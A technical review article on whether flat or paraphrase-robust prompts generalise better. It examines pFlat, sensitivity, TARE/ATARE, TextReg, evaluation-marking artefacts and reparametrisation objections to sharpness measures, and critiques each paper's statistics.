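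The choice matters if $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for comparing two sets of probabilities. When the two predictions agree, cross-entropy equals the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how unsure the model is, rather than zero. Suppose one prompt gives probabilities of 90% and 10% for two answers, and noise changes them to 80% and 20%. The cross-entropy is 0.36, of which 0.33 is entropy. With another prompt, the model starts at 99% and 1%, and noise changes this to 90% and 10%. The cross-entropy is 0.13, of which 0.06 is entropy. The noise had a larger effect on the second prompt (0.07 compared with 0.04), but the average of $g$ would make that prompt look much flatter because the model was more confident.

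Subtracting the entropy leaves the KL divergence between the ordinary and noisy predictions, which is zero if nothing changes. For small noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, its average for one input is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim f_\theta}\big\|\nabla_\theta \ln f_\theta(\hat y)\big\|^2.$$

This is the average squared slope of the loss if the labels $\hat y$ came from the model's own predictions instead of from people. It is related to the gradient norm but not equal to it. If one example has a slope of 3 and another a slope of −3, the loss averaged over both has a slope of 0, but the average squared slope is 9.

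According to the appendix, pFlat approximates the gradient norm precisely when the model's predictions match the true labels. But if the model gives every right answer a probability of 1, the loss is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero. Noise can still raise the loss, and the average of $g$ then equals that rise, which depends on the curvature. In this case the label-free score is arguably more useful than the gradient norm it is meant to approximate.

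### Twenty instructions and four small models

Shen and colleagues tested pFlat on GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. The six tasks were to sort news articles by topic (AGNews), encyclopaedia entries by category (DBpedia), questions by type (TREC) and film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), and to judge whether one text follows from another (RTE and CB). For each task they wrote 20 instructions, and they added five randomly chosen worked examples to each. They estimated pFlat from five draws of noise with a variance of 0.0001, and averaged the results over three random seeds. (The instructions that the appendix lists for SST-2 ask whether a premise supports a hypothesis, which has nothing to do with sentiment. This may be a slip in the appendix.)

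They did not add pFlat to the true prompt loss, because that needs labels. They used two label-free substitutes from 2022 instead. One is sensitivity, a score from Chen and colleagues that counts how often the model's answer changes when the prompt is altered slightly. The other is mutual information, which Sorensen and colleagues proposed:

$$\text{MI} = H\big(\text{average prediction}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{prediction}\big).$$

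Here $H$ is the entropy. Mutual information is high if the model is confident about each input but gives different answers to different inputs.

The table below shows each score's correlation with test accuracy, averaged over the four models and five of the six tasks (the published correlations leave out TREC). The last column covers all six tasks and shows the accuracy of the prompt chosen using that score as a percentage of the accuracy of the best of the 20 prompts, which Shen and colleagues call Rate.

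| Score | Average correlation | Lowest to highest | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.30 | 86.3% |
| Sensitivity | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.14 | 85.2% |
| pFlat | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.24 | – |
| Mutual information and sensitivity | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.28 | – |
| Mutual information and pFlat | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 94.3% |
| Sensitivity and pFlat | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.33 | 94.6% |

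Adding pFlat raised Rate in all 48 comparisons. With mutual information on AGNews, for example, Rate rose from 86.8% to 91.9% for the smallest model and from 88.6% to 97.4% for the largest. The effect on the correlations was less consistent. Adding pFlat to mutual information lowered the correlation in five of 20 cases and raised it by only about 0.03 on average.

In their abstract, Shen and colleagues put the average improvement over earlier scores at 5% in accuracy and 10% in correlation.

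The sign of the pFlat correlations is also puzzling. A higher pFlat means a sharper prompt, so if flat prompts are better, pFlat should correlate negatively with accuracy, but 19 of the 20 published correlations are positive. Read literally, they would mean that sharper prompts did better. Shen and colleagues presumably reversed pFlat's sign before computing the correlations, but they don't mention doing so.

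### The prompt that always gives the same answer

Flatness alone can't show that a prompt works well. Suppose a prompt makes the model answer "sports" for every news article, with a probability of 97%. A little noise in the weights will not change that answer, so the prompt is extremely flat, but with four equally common topics it is wrong three times out of four. Shen and colleagues make the general point through their objective, which uses flatness only as a correction to the loss.

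Mutual information excludes this prompt. Every prediction is the same, so the average prediction has the same entropy as each single one, and the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, is zero, the lowest possible value. But mutual information can also favour a bad prompt. If a prompt makes the model consistently swap "sports" and "business", its mutual information is as high as if all the answers were right.

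Low sensitivity doesn't rule out a prompt that always produces "sports", since such a prompt will probably still do so after a slight rewording. Shen and colleagues derive sensitivity as a stand-in for the loss, but they say the two coincide only if the model's predictions match the true labels. In that case, there is no need for a measure to help choose a prompt.

It is therefore surprising that sensitivity was the better score to combine with pFlat in the experiment. Its own correlation with accuracy was about zero on average, and adding a useless score to a weakly useful one normally makes the result worse. Adding sensitivity can raise the correlation with accuracy from 0.19 to 0.27 only if the two scores are strongly negatively correlated, at around −0.7. Prompts that are less affected by noise in the weights would then tend to be more affected by rewording. That would be an important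 finding, but Shen and colleagues don't report how the two scores were related.

A Rate of 86% is not far above what a useless prompt could achieve on a yes-or-no task such as RTE. The prompt that sensitivity and pFlat picked for the largest GPT-2 got 61.9% of RTE right when it included eight worked examples. Always answering "yes" would get about half right, which is 81% of that score.

### How much the correlations can bear

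A correlation of 0.25 from 20 prompts is very uncertain. The usual method converts it with Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+0.25}{1-0.25} = 0.255,$$

which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{20-3} = 0.243$. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.22 to 0.62. A single result like this is compatible with a fairly strong relationship, with none, and with a weak one in the wrong direction.

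Averaging over several tasks helps, but the 20 combinations of model and task are not independent tests, because all four models were tested on the same tasks with the same instructions. If we count the five tasks as independent and the four models as repeats, the interval around an average correlation of 0.25 is roughly 0.04 to 0.44. So the combined scores probably carry some information about accuracy. It is less clear how much pFlat contributes, at least when combined with mutual information, which has a correlation of 0.22 without it.

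The published correlations vary less than they should if each came from 20 prompts. Chance alone would give them a standard deviation of about 0.24, or 0.14 if the three seeds were fully independent repeats, but for sensitivity and pFlat together, the standard deviation across the 20 combinations is 0.03. This may be because each correlation covers many different sets of worked examples, and so has far more than 20 data points. The interval would then be narrower for these particular instructions, but each task would still have only 20 of them, all written by the same people.

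The improvement in Rate is also larger than the change in correlation would explain. If scores and accuracies are roughly normally distributed, choosing prompts by a score with correlation $\rho$ should give an average accuracy that is a fraction $\rho$ of the way from the average prompt's to the best prompt's. Increasing the correlation from 0.22 to 0.25 should therefore reduce the shortfall from the best prompt by about 4%. With mutual information, the shortfall fell by more than half, from 13.7% to 5.7%.

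The labels may explain some of this. Shen and colleagues set $\alpha$ using eight labelled sentences per class, or 32 for AGNews. Different values of $\alpha$ can rank different prompts first, so choosing the value that works best on labelled sentences partly selects prompts by their accuracy on those sentences. Mutual information and sensitivity were not tuned on labels when used alone. Shen and colleagues also did not test whether another score with a tuned weight would have done as well as pFlat.

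In one comparison, on AGNews, Shen and colleagues did give both methods the same number of examples. They chose prompts either by accuracy on $n$ labelled examples or by a combined score that included pFlat and also used $n$ examples, for $n$ from 16 to 512. The combined scores led to better prompts when $n$ was below about 500, and the advantage shrank as $n$ grew. Shen and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift between a small labelled set and the test set, but both sets come from the same source, so the problem is ordinary sampling error. For a prompt with a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 12 percentage points with 16 examples and 2 with 500.

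An advantage is plausible with 16 examples but hard to explain with several hundred. If the true accuracies of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 6 points, accuracy on just 16 examples should correlate with true accuracy at about 0.44, which is higher than any correlation in the table. The comparison covers only one task, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it to save labels.

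None of these tests concerns brittle generalisation directly. Shen and colleagues wrote their instructions by hand rather than fitting them to examples, so the instructions had little opportunity to overfit. They measured accuracy on the same task's test set, with no designed shift to another kind of input. They also didn't compare prompts of equal loss, which the equal-loss claim requires. At most, the experiment shows that flatness helps to identify good prompts. It doesn't show whether a flat prompt that looks good on its first examples is more likely to stay good.

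### Training a flat soft prompt

Shen and colleagues also tried prefix-tuning, a way of training a soft prompt. They trained prefixes ten tokens long for the second-smallest GPT-2, once with the standard optimiser Adam and once with SAM, at the same learning rate. Accuracy rose with SAM on all three tasks (SNLI is another test of whether one text follows from another):

| Task | Adam | SAM |
|---|---|---|
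| SST-2 | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| AGNews | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| SNLI | 72.5% | 73.3% |

The gains are small but probably real, since the standard deviations were 0.1 or 0.2 points. In prefix-tuning the model's weights stay fixed and only the prefix changes, so SAM looks for the most harmful change to the prefix. The gains therefore concern sharpness in prompt space and are not further evidence for pFlat. Shen and colleagues conclude that flatter soft prompts perform better, but they report only accuracy, not how flat the trained prefixes were. Later work has adopted this use of SAM more than it has adopted pFlat. For instance, *Flatness Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* describes sharpness-aware training of soft prompts, followed by a stage that uses the flatness found in training to adapt the model to each test image.

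### No repetition on current models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the pFlat experiment on a current model, so the results for written prompts rest on GPT-2. Its largest version scored only 65.7% on SST-2, a two-way classification task, with the chosen prompt and eight worked examples. On AGNews the benefit of pFlat grew with model size, but four sizes of one old family are a poor basis for predicting what happens in models hundreds of times larger. The total noise also grew with model size, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight adds up to a step of length 111 in the smallest GPT-2 and 387 in the largest.

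Recent methods for choosing prompts mostly disturb something other than the weights. Wan and colleagues vary the wording, which also works for models that are available only through an interface. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a choice among five variants of each of 100 prompts, using label-free scores from a single pass over the prompt. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the disturbance is simply running the evaluation $K$ times under different conditions, such as random seeds. One of its selection rules picks the prompt with the highest value of

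$$\bar s - z\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt K},$$

where $\bar s$ is the prompt's average score, $s_d$ the standard deviation of its scores and $z$ the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the objective of Shen and colleagues, performance with a penalty for instability, but a prompt can be stable from run to run and still be sharp in the weights.

Researchers still add noise to weights for other purposes. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how benchmark scores respond to Gaussian noise, and compares the landscape to a basin. If a model's scores stay level inside the basin and collapse outside it, very small noise might hardly distinguish one prompt from another, and the amount of noise would matter a great deal. Shen and colleagues found that too much noise made their score less useful, but they give the best variance as 0.0001 in one place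 and 0.00001 in another.

*TuneAhead* (2026) contains a score that avoids the problems with pFlat's definition. Its purpose is to predict from a short trial run how well a model will do after fine-tuning on a given dataset, and it measures the average rise in loss over $K$ draws of noise:

$$\Delta L = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[L(\theta+\delta^{(k)}) - L(\theta)\Big].$$

This measure subtracts the loss without noise, so it does not cancel to zero and contains no leftover entropy. *TuneAhead* reports that $\Delta L$ separates datasets that generalise well from those that the trial run overfits. Using noise avoids estimating the Hessian directly, which is unstable and takes too much compute for large language models.

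One could compute the same quantity for each prompt by replacing $L$ with the prompt loss, though this requires labels. With only a few noise draws, the slope of the prompt loss would add random error, because the increases and decreases it causes cancel only on average. Pairing each noise vector $\delta$ with $-\delta$ removes that error.

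## Measuring how a prompted behaviour reacts to rewording

To test how a prompt reacts to rewording, researchers write several versions of it, run them on the same examples, and measure how much the answers or the loss change. The result depends on who writes the versions, how far the wording may stray from the original, and how researchers score the answers.

### Answers that change with the wording

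Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, defined the sensitivity score that Shen and colleagues later combined with pFlat. For a prompt $p$, an input $x$ and a set $P$ of altered prompts, it is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p'\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(p,x)\neq \hat y(p',x)\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the label the model predicts and the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ. If three of ten rewordings change the label, the sensitivity is 0.3.

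Their prompts contained an instruction and a few worked examples. They replaced the instruction with one that another person had written for the same task, automatically paraphrased it or dropped words from it, or reordered the examples. They tested GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) on ten classification datasets. Replacing the instruction had the largest effect, changing the model's label 43% of the time on GPT-J and 50% on GPT-Neo. Some of these replacements also changed the meaning slightly. Asking whether a product review is positive, for example, differs slightly from asking whether the reviewer would recommend the product.

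These percentages include a correction for label bias. A model can look stable only because it favours one label whatever the prompt, like the model that always answers "sports". To correct for this, Chen and colleagues grouped the model's predictions into clusters and matched each cluster to a label. The correction roughly doubled the measured sensitivity.

After the correction, sensitive predictions were more often wrong. The correlation between sensitivity and accuracy averaged between −0.28 and −0.40, depending on the model and the kind of change, but varied a lot between datasets. For GPT-J, it was −0.82 when Chen and colleagues reordered the examples in a task about encyclopaedia entries, and 0.04 when they swapped the instructions in a question-answering task.

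However, this correlation compares predictions rather than prompts. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions are clear and 20 are ambiguous, and that every prompt gets the clear ones right and guesses at random on the others, with a 50% chance of getting each right. Sensitivity is zero on the clear questions and high on the ambiguous ones, and its correlation with correctness is about −0.67. Yet all the prompts are equally good and equally sensitive, so sensitivity cannot help anyone choose between them. This may be why Shen and colleagues, who compared prompts, found an average correlation of about zero between sensitivity and accuracy.

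Sensitivity may therefore be more useful for deciding which answers to distrust. Chen and colleagues had the models abstain on the most sensitive inputs, and compared this with abstaining when the model's top label had a low probability. With swapped instructions, the sensitivity rule scored 4.1 points higher on GPT-J and 5.0 points higher on GPT-Neo. The score averages the quality of the remaining answers over different rates of abstention.

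### The worst of several paraphrases

To compare prompts by their sharpness, one needs a number for each prompt. Wan and colleagues get one from the loss. They define a neighbourhood $B(p,\rho)$, which contains every prompt within a distance $\rho$ of $p$, and take the highest loss in it:

$$L_S(p,\rho)=\max_{p'\in B(p,\rho)} L_D(p').$$

Textual sharpness is the difference between $L_S$ and the loss of $p$ itself. The paper's method, TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving), searches for a prompt with a low $L_S$, which is not necessarily flat. For example, a prompt with a 10% error rate, whose worst paraphrase has a 20% error rate, beats a flat prompt that gets 25% wrong in every wording.

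Wan and colleagues rely on a language model to determine which prompts are close. They prompt a strong model, the generator, to produce slightly different versions of the original prompt. They instruct it to keep the core intent, make only minor changes, and look for versions that might perform worse. The instruction doesn't include a value for $\rho$.

One round of the search works like this:

1. The method draws three training examples.
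2. The generator writes three paraphrases of the current prompt. The model under test answers the three examples with each of them, and the paraphrase with the highest loss becomes the worst neighbour.
3. A second strong model, the optimiser, receives the current prompt, the worst neighbour, the losses of both and written feedback on the neighbour's answers. It proposes a new prompt.
4. The generator writes three paraphrases of the current prompt and three of the proposal. The prompt whose worst paraphrase has the lower loss wins.
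5. The change stands only if the new worst neighbour does at least as well on a separate validation set as the old one did.

The search runs for 12 rounds and so uses 36 training examples. (With three paraphrases and three examples, chance has a large say in which paraphrase looks worst.)

In the object-counting example, the starting prompt introduces a helpful counting assistant, asks it to count objects, and ends "Think step by step and then provide only the final numerical answer." One paraphrase describes a supportive assistant who tallies, and another asks the model to reflect on each step and "present only the final numerical answer". All the paraphrases keep the persona, task, method and output format. The loss in this example is 0 if the output is a single whole number, as required, and 1 otherwise. If one paraphrase led the model to write "There are 3 objects" where the original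 prompt led it to write "3", that paraphrase would become the worst neighbour, and the optimiser might respond by making the format rule harder to misread. Wan and colleagues suggest that such a search would move from "Count the items below", which might fail when rephrased, towards "List the items one by one and count them". These examples are illustrations, not measured results.

The generator does not always produce true paraphrases. In a sample optimiser input in the appendix, the original prompt tells the model to think step by step and the altered prompt leaves this out. If accuracy fell after that change, the missing instruction could be the cause, so the fall would be weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. The sample also lists a loss of 1 for all three questions, although the one answer it shows (four animals) is right. The example may just be careless, but an optimiser given such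 losses would revise prompts that already worked.

### Giving the parts of a prompt different weights

A second version of the method, ATARE, treats some parts of a prompt as more fragile than others. It measures distance as

$$d(p,p')=\|W\,\Delta(p,p')\|_2,$$

where $\Delta$ lists how much each part has changed and $W$ multiplies each change by a weight. If the format rule has a weight of 3 and the persona a weight of 1, a radius of 3 allows the persona to change three times as much as the format rule.

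In the published version, a language model assigns each part of the prompt to one of three tiers. Constraints such as the output format get minimal changes, advice on method gets moderate ones, and style can change freely. For example, the helpful assistant can become a "cheerful counter". In an earlier version of the paper, Wan and colleagues instead described weighting each part according to how much the loss rose when a paraphrase changed it. Both versions contain the same results and the same instruction for sorting parts into tiers, so the tiers probably produced the results.

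Even light editing can change a prompt's meaning. One of ATARE's sample paraphrases includes the phrase "only the final digit answer", which a model could interpret as the last digit of the total.

ATARE also searches least around the parts of the prompt that it estimates are most fragile. This keeps the paraphrases close in meaning, but a low worst-case loss then doesn't show that the format rule can be safely reworded. Someone who edits the prompt later may not know which sentence to leave alone.

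### What the accuracy figures show

Wan and colleagues tested both methods on counting objects, working out when a person was free (temporal sequences), tracking five shuffled objects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ran everything twice, once with GPT-4o writing the paraphrases and new prompts and once with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives averages over the five models and both runs. The first column shows results for a plain instruction to think step by step.

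| Task | Step by step | TextGrad | TARE | ATARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 84.0% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| Temporal sequences | 87.4% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 75.0% | 79.7% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.3% |

With GPT-4o as the helper, ATARE's largest gain over TextGrad was for Llama 3 8B on shuffled objects, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 67.7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the helper, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 78.5%, the largest gain of all. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 99.0% on that task with every method, which left little to improve. Llama 3 8B scored 81.8% on GSM8K with every method, including the plain instruction, perhaps because the searches never changed the prompt. Fu and colleagues, who used a similar procedure, found that GSM8K prompts almost never changed when they accepted only updates that didn't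 lower validation accuracy.

Three of the four tasks had only 100 test questions, so a three-point gain on one of them means three more correct answers. Figures such as 67.7% must be averages over several runs, but Wan and colleagues don't report how many runs there were or how much the results varied. Still, ATARE beat TextGrad in 36 of the 40 comparisons and tied in the other four, which would be surprising if the advantage were only noise.

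It is much less clear that flatness caused the advantage. Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that their prompts "preserve accuracy under paraphrasing", but they don't report how accurate the final prompts are after rewording. All the results they report, including those in the appendix, are for ordinary test accuracy. They also don't report the sharpness of any prompt, so readers can't check whether flatter prompts did better on the test questions.

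One of their experiments gives some reason for doubt. They varied the number of paraphrases in the inner search, and separately the number used to choose between prompts, from one to eight. Reducing either to one lowered accuracy only slightly. An inner search with one paraphrase can't select the most harmful of several, so most of the benefit apparently did not depend on comparing paraphrases at that stage. Removing the inner search altogether clearly lowered accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that feedback on a reworded prompt is useful even if the rewording isn't especially harmful.

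### Prompts that fit one source too closely

TARE's test questions came from the same source as its training examples. Fu and colleagues treat failure on harder versions of a task as a different problem from fragility under rewording. In symbols, their measure of a prompt's wastefulness is

$$I(p)=|p|\,\big(1-\bar s(p)\big),$$

where $|p|$ is its length in tokens and $\bar s$ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A prompt of 40 tokens whose rules apply to 90% of inputs scores 4. One of 350 tokens whose rules apply to half of them scores 175.

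TextGrad's prompts for the puzzles grew from 41 tokens to 246 after three rounds and 351 after twelve. Meanwhile, average accuracy on the seven-object versions fell from 42.0% to 39.8% on two of the models. With TextReg, Fu and colleagues' own optimiser, prompts ended at 160 tokens and accuracy at 47.0%. Length does not fully explain the differences in accuracy, because REVOLVE's prompts were even shorter, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9%.

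Besides rejecting rules for special cases, TextReg discards purely stylistic feedback. It keeps a running list of accepted rules, because recurring advice is more likely to be general. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a language model judges whether the rules have become narrower. The resulting instruction to compress or generalise affects only how the optimiser words a correction, so the optimiser can still add a necessary rule that is long or specific. TextReg never calculates $I(p)$, because nobody can count the share of inputs to which a rule applies.

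The next table shows the average accuracy of four small models on harder puzzles when given prompts optimised on three-object ones. "Ordering" means deducing the order of objects from clues, and "tracking" means following shuffled objects. In the fourth column, TextGrad could try eight rewrites per round, which raised its number of GPT-4o calls to match TextReg's. The fifth column shows TextGrad with a penalty for long prompts.

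| Puzzles | Step by step | TextGrad | TextGrad, equal budget | TextGrad, length penalty | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, 5 objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| Ordering, 7 objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 60.2% | 68.4% |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 58.6% | 64.1% |

On the ordering puzzles, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the plain instruction. TextReg did best throughout, but its average lead over TextGrad shrank from 7.0 points to 2.3 once both had the same budget. TARE's average lead of 2.6 points (3.6 for ATARE) may also partly reflect a larger budget, because TARE tests more prompts per round than TextGrad and Wan and colleagues did not equalise the budgets.

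Some of the remaining effect comes from the switch from Qwen2.5-7B to other models. On the seven-object tracking puzzles, TextReg led TextGrad by 10.3 points when prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-7B were used with Llama 3 8B. Optimising the prompts on Llama 3 8B itself raised TextGrad's accuracy from 38.0% to 47.6% and reduced the lead to 3.2 points. So a prompt can overfit to the model it was optimised on, as well as to the examples.

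With Qwen2.5-7B answering fresh three-object tracking puzzles, TextGrad's prompts scored 89.8% and TextReg's 86.0%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy on the original task would have picked TextGrad's prompts, which did worse on the harder puzzles. Textual sharpness might give a warning that held-out accuracy doesn't, if prompts full of narrow rules are also more sensitive to rewording. To check this, one could measure the sharpness of TextGrad's prompts after each round and see whether it rises as accuracy on the harder puzzles falls. Fu and colleagues have prompts from every round but did not report how paraphrasing affects any of them.

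### Fragile models or fragile marking

A rewording can change the score without changing what the model gets right. Suppose the right option is B and the model writes "The second one". A person would mark this correct, but a program that looks for the letter B would mark it wrong. If one wording tends to produce letters and another sentences, the program makes the model look fragile.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and marked the answers both by the usual rules and with a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) that judged whether an answer matched the right one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities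 the model gives to the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The range was probably 1.7.)

Rankings of models became more stable too. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark it was 0.96 with either kind of marking, because the rules there allow for different ways of writing the same expression. The problem therefore seems to be rigid marking rather than automatic marking in general. The choice of judge also affected the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged itself and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

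Individual answers can change with the template even when average accuracy is stable. For each benchmark, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, while for the other 27% at least one template changed the outcome. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share was 48%. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the differences came from the templates and not from random sampling. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as a sign that templates hardly matter. That is fair for a benchmark average, where changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel, but not for someone who needs a particular answer to be reliable.

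The marking problem applies to TARE. Wan and colleagues used strict exact matching on the final answer, and they call the format rule sensitive because even a minor paraphrase of it often causes "parsing failures". Some of TARE's gains may therefore come from prompts that keep answers in the right format without improving counting or arithmetic. Marking the same outputs with a judge would show how much of the gain comes from formatting. The distinction matters for generalisation because a model that loses the format needs a different fix from one that loses the ability. It makes no difference to some users, since a program that expects a number will fail on a sentence even if the sentence contains the right answer.

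Hua and colleagues tested GPT-4o's paraphrases of ordinary prompts, not the kind of prompt that most worries Wan and colleagues. Nobody had optimised these templates on a few examples or searched for harmful versions, so average variation across them could be small even if slight rewording makes some optimised prompts perform much worse. Bad measurement can also hide sensitivity as well as exaggerate it, as Chen and colleagues found with label bias.

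### Feedback that does not behave like a gradient

In TextGrad and its successors, a language model reads the wrong answers and writes advice on how to change the prompt. This advice is called a textual gradient, by analogy with calculus. Wan and colleagues extend the analogy by comparing their use of the worst paraphrase to SAM's use of the worst nearby weights.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the analogy by giving the optimiser wrong answers. A true gradient computed from wrong answers would push the prompt towards producing them. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions (GPQA Diamond), logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. For the arithmetic, they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the right answer. Test accuracy was not significantly lower on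 any of the three tasks than after optimisation on right answers.

They ran each basic set-up 30 times, which gave a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), so they could have missed smaller harm. The versions that also chose prompts on a validation set had only five runs, which lowered the chance to 12%, so those results are weak evidence on their own. Leaving the answers out altogether caused a significant fall in performance on the logic puzzles, but not on the other tasks.

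Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that optimisation mostly improves general instructions, such as the answer format, reasoning in steps, or not concluding "unknown" too readily. The optimiser can learn these from the model's outputs even if the answers it receives are wrong. This seems at odds with the prompts that Fu and colleagues describe, which accumulate rules for special cases. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far stronger than the 7-billion-weight model on which Fu and colleagues optimised most of their prompts, so it may have needed fewer such rules.

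The criticism affects TARE's explanation more than its measure. Textual sharpness depends only on the losses of a prompt and its paraphrases, not on feedback. TARE also compares actual losses when it chooses between the current prompt and a proposed one, which works however the proposal was produced. But the criticism weakens the idea that written feedback from the worst paraphrase leads to less sharp prompts. The optimiser may just be suggesting clearer prompts, some of which are better.

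### Close in space but not in meaning

Distance and slope have their ordinary meanings for soft prompts, but two soft prompts that are close together can still produce different behaviour. Soft prompts therefore may not avoid the difficulties with paraphrase.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, trained 4,800 soft prompts for 40 visual concepts, using an image generator, an object detector and an image classifier. They started each training run from the vector of an ordinary word and looked for solutions close to it. Solutions near words unrelated to the concept worked about as well as those near related words. In one case, the nearest word to a trained vector was "cat", but the model generated a vase.

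They compare these vectors to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input that cause a model to make mistakes. The changes mostly act on the last layers of the part of the model that processes text, and they generally fail when transferred to another model or starting word.

This is a problem for worst-case sharpness in vector space. If a short step from "cat" can make the model draw a vase, then "cat" is an extremely sharp prompt for drawing cats, and so is almost every other word for its own subject. A search within that radius could find a vector that breaks any prompt, even one that would still work if a word were replaced with a synonym. A much smaller radius might still distinguish between prompts, and random noise would rarely produce the vectors that Trabucco and colleagues needed 1,000 training steps to find. But neither a smaller step nor random noise represents a rewording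 that a person might write.

The evidence is from image models, and written prompts in a language model may behave differently. But Trabucco and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Khashabi and colleagues, which found that the words closest to a language model's soft prompts often have nothing to do with the task. These findings are a reason to be careful about measuring the closeness of written prompts by the distance between their numerical representations, one of the options Wan and colleagues mentioned in their earlier version. Asking a language model for paraphrases avoids that problem, but it relies on the model's judgement of what counts as close.

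Sharpness in vector space can still carry some information. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* studies CLIP with soft prompts that adapt to each test image, and reports that the model is better calibrated with prompts in flatter regions, meaning that its confidence is closer to its accuracy. Starting the adaptation from a prompt trained to be insensitive to small random changes reduced the average calibration error over ten datasets from 11.7 to 4.1 percentage points, while accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 65.4%. Most of the improvement in calibration came from avoiding damage by the adaptation itself, since CLIP with an ordinary written prompt and no adaptation had an error of 4.7 points.

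## Why raw sharpness numbers can mislead

The sharpness of a model's weights can rise fiftyfold without changing any of its answers. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved this for a common kind of network in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), and their result is still the main objection to explaining generalisation by flatness. The model's confidence and the choice of perturbation can also distort sharpness measurements, and these are probably the bigger problems when comparing prompts.

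### One function, many sets of weights

Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight $b$ and then by a weight $a$, so that only the product $ab$ affects the output. If the right product is 1, let the loss be $(ab-1)^2/2$. It is zero at $a=b=1$ and also at $a=10$, $b=0.1$, and these two networks give the same output for every input. Wherever $ab=1$, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1\\ 1 & a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

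and its eigenvalues are 0 and $a^2+b^2$. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second. A step of length 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by about 0.01 in the first and 0.5 in the second, where $b$ is so small that such a step can double it or wipe it out.

Dinh and colleagues studied networks of rectifier units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network can be reparametrised without changing its outputs, by multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number. They proved that in a network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. So for every flat network that does well on new inputs, there is a sharp one that does equally well.

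Measuring the size of the valley instead of its curvature doesn't help. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues proved that this region has infinite volume around every minimum of such a network with non-zero layers, so by this definition they are all equally flat. In the example, the region is a band that follows the curve $ab=1$ forever.

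Rescaling can make the example network look much sharper, but never flatter than the balanced version, because $a^2+b^2$ is at least 2 when $ab=1$. A high reading may therefore come from unbalanced weights, but it is harder to produce a misleadingly low one by rescaling.

Training itself may produce such unbalanced weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of measures meant to predict generalisation, considers networks whose outputs don't depend on the overall scale of their weights. It proves that a training schedule with a fixed learning rate and one with an exponentially increasing rate produce the same predictor at every step. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can therefore grow by orders of magnitude while the test error doesn't change.

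### Two prompts on one model

Comparing two prompts on the same model avoids much of this problem. Both prompts run on identical weights, so the comparison isn't affected by the differences in scale that make pFlat values hard to compare between models.

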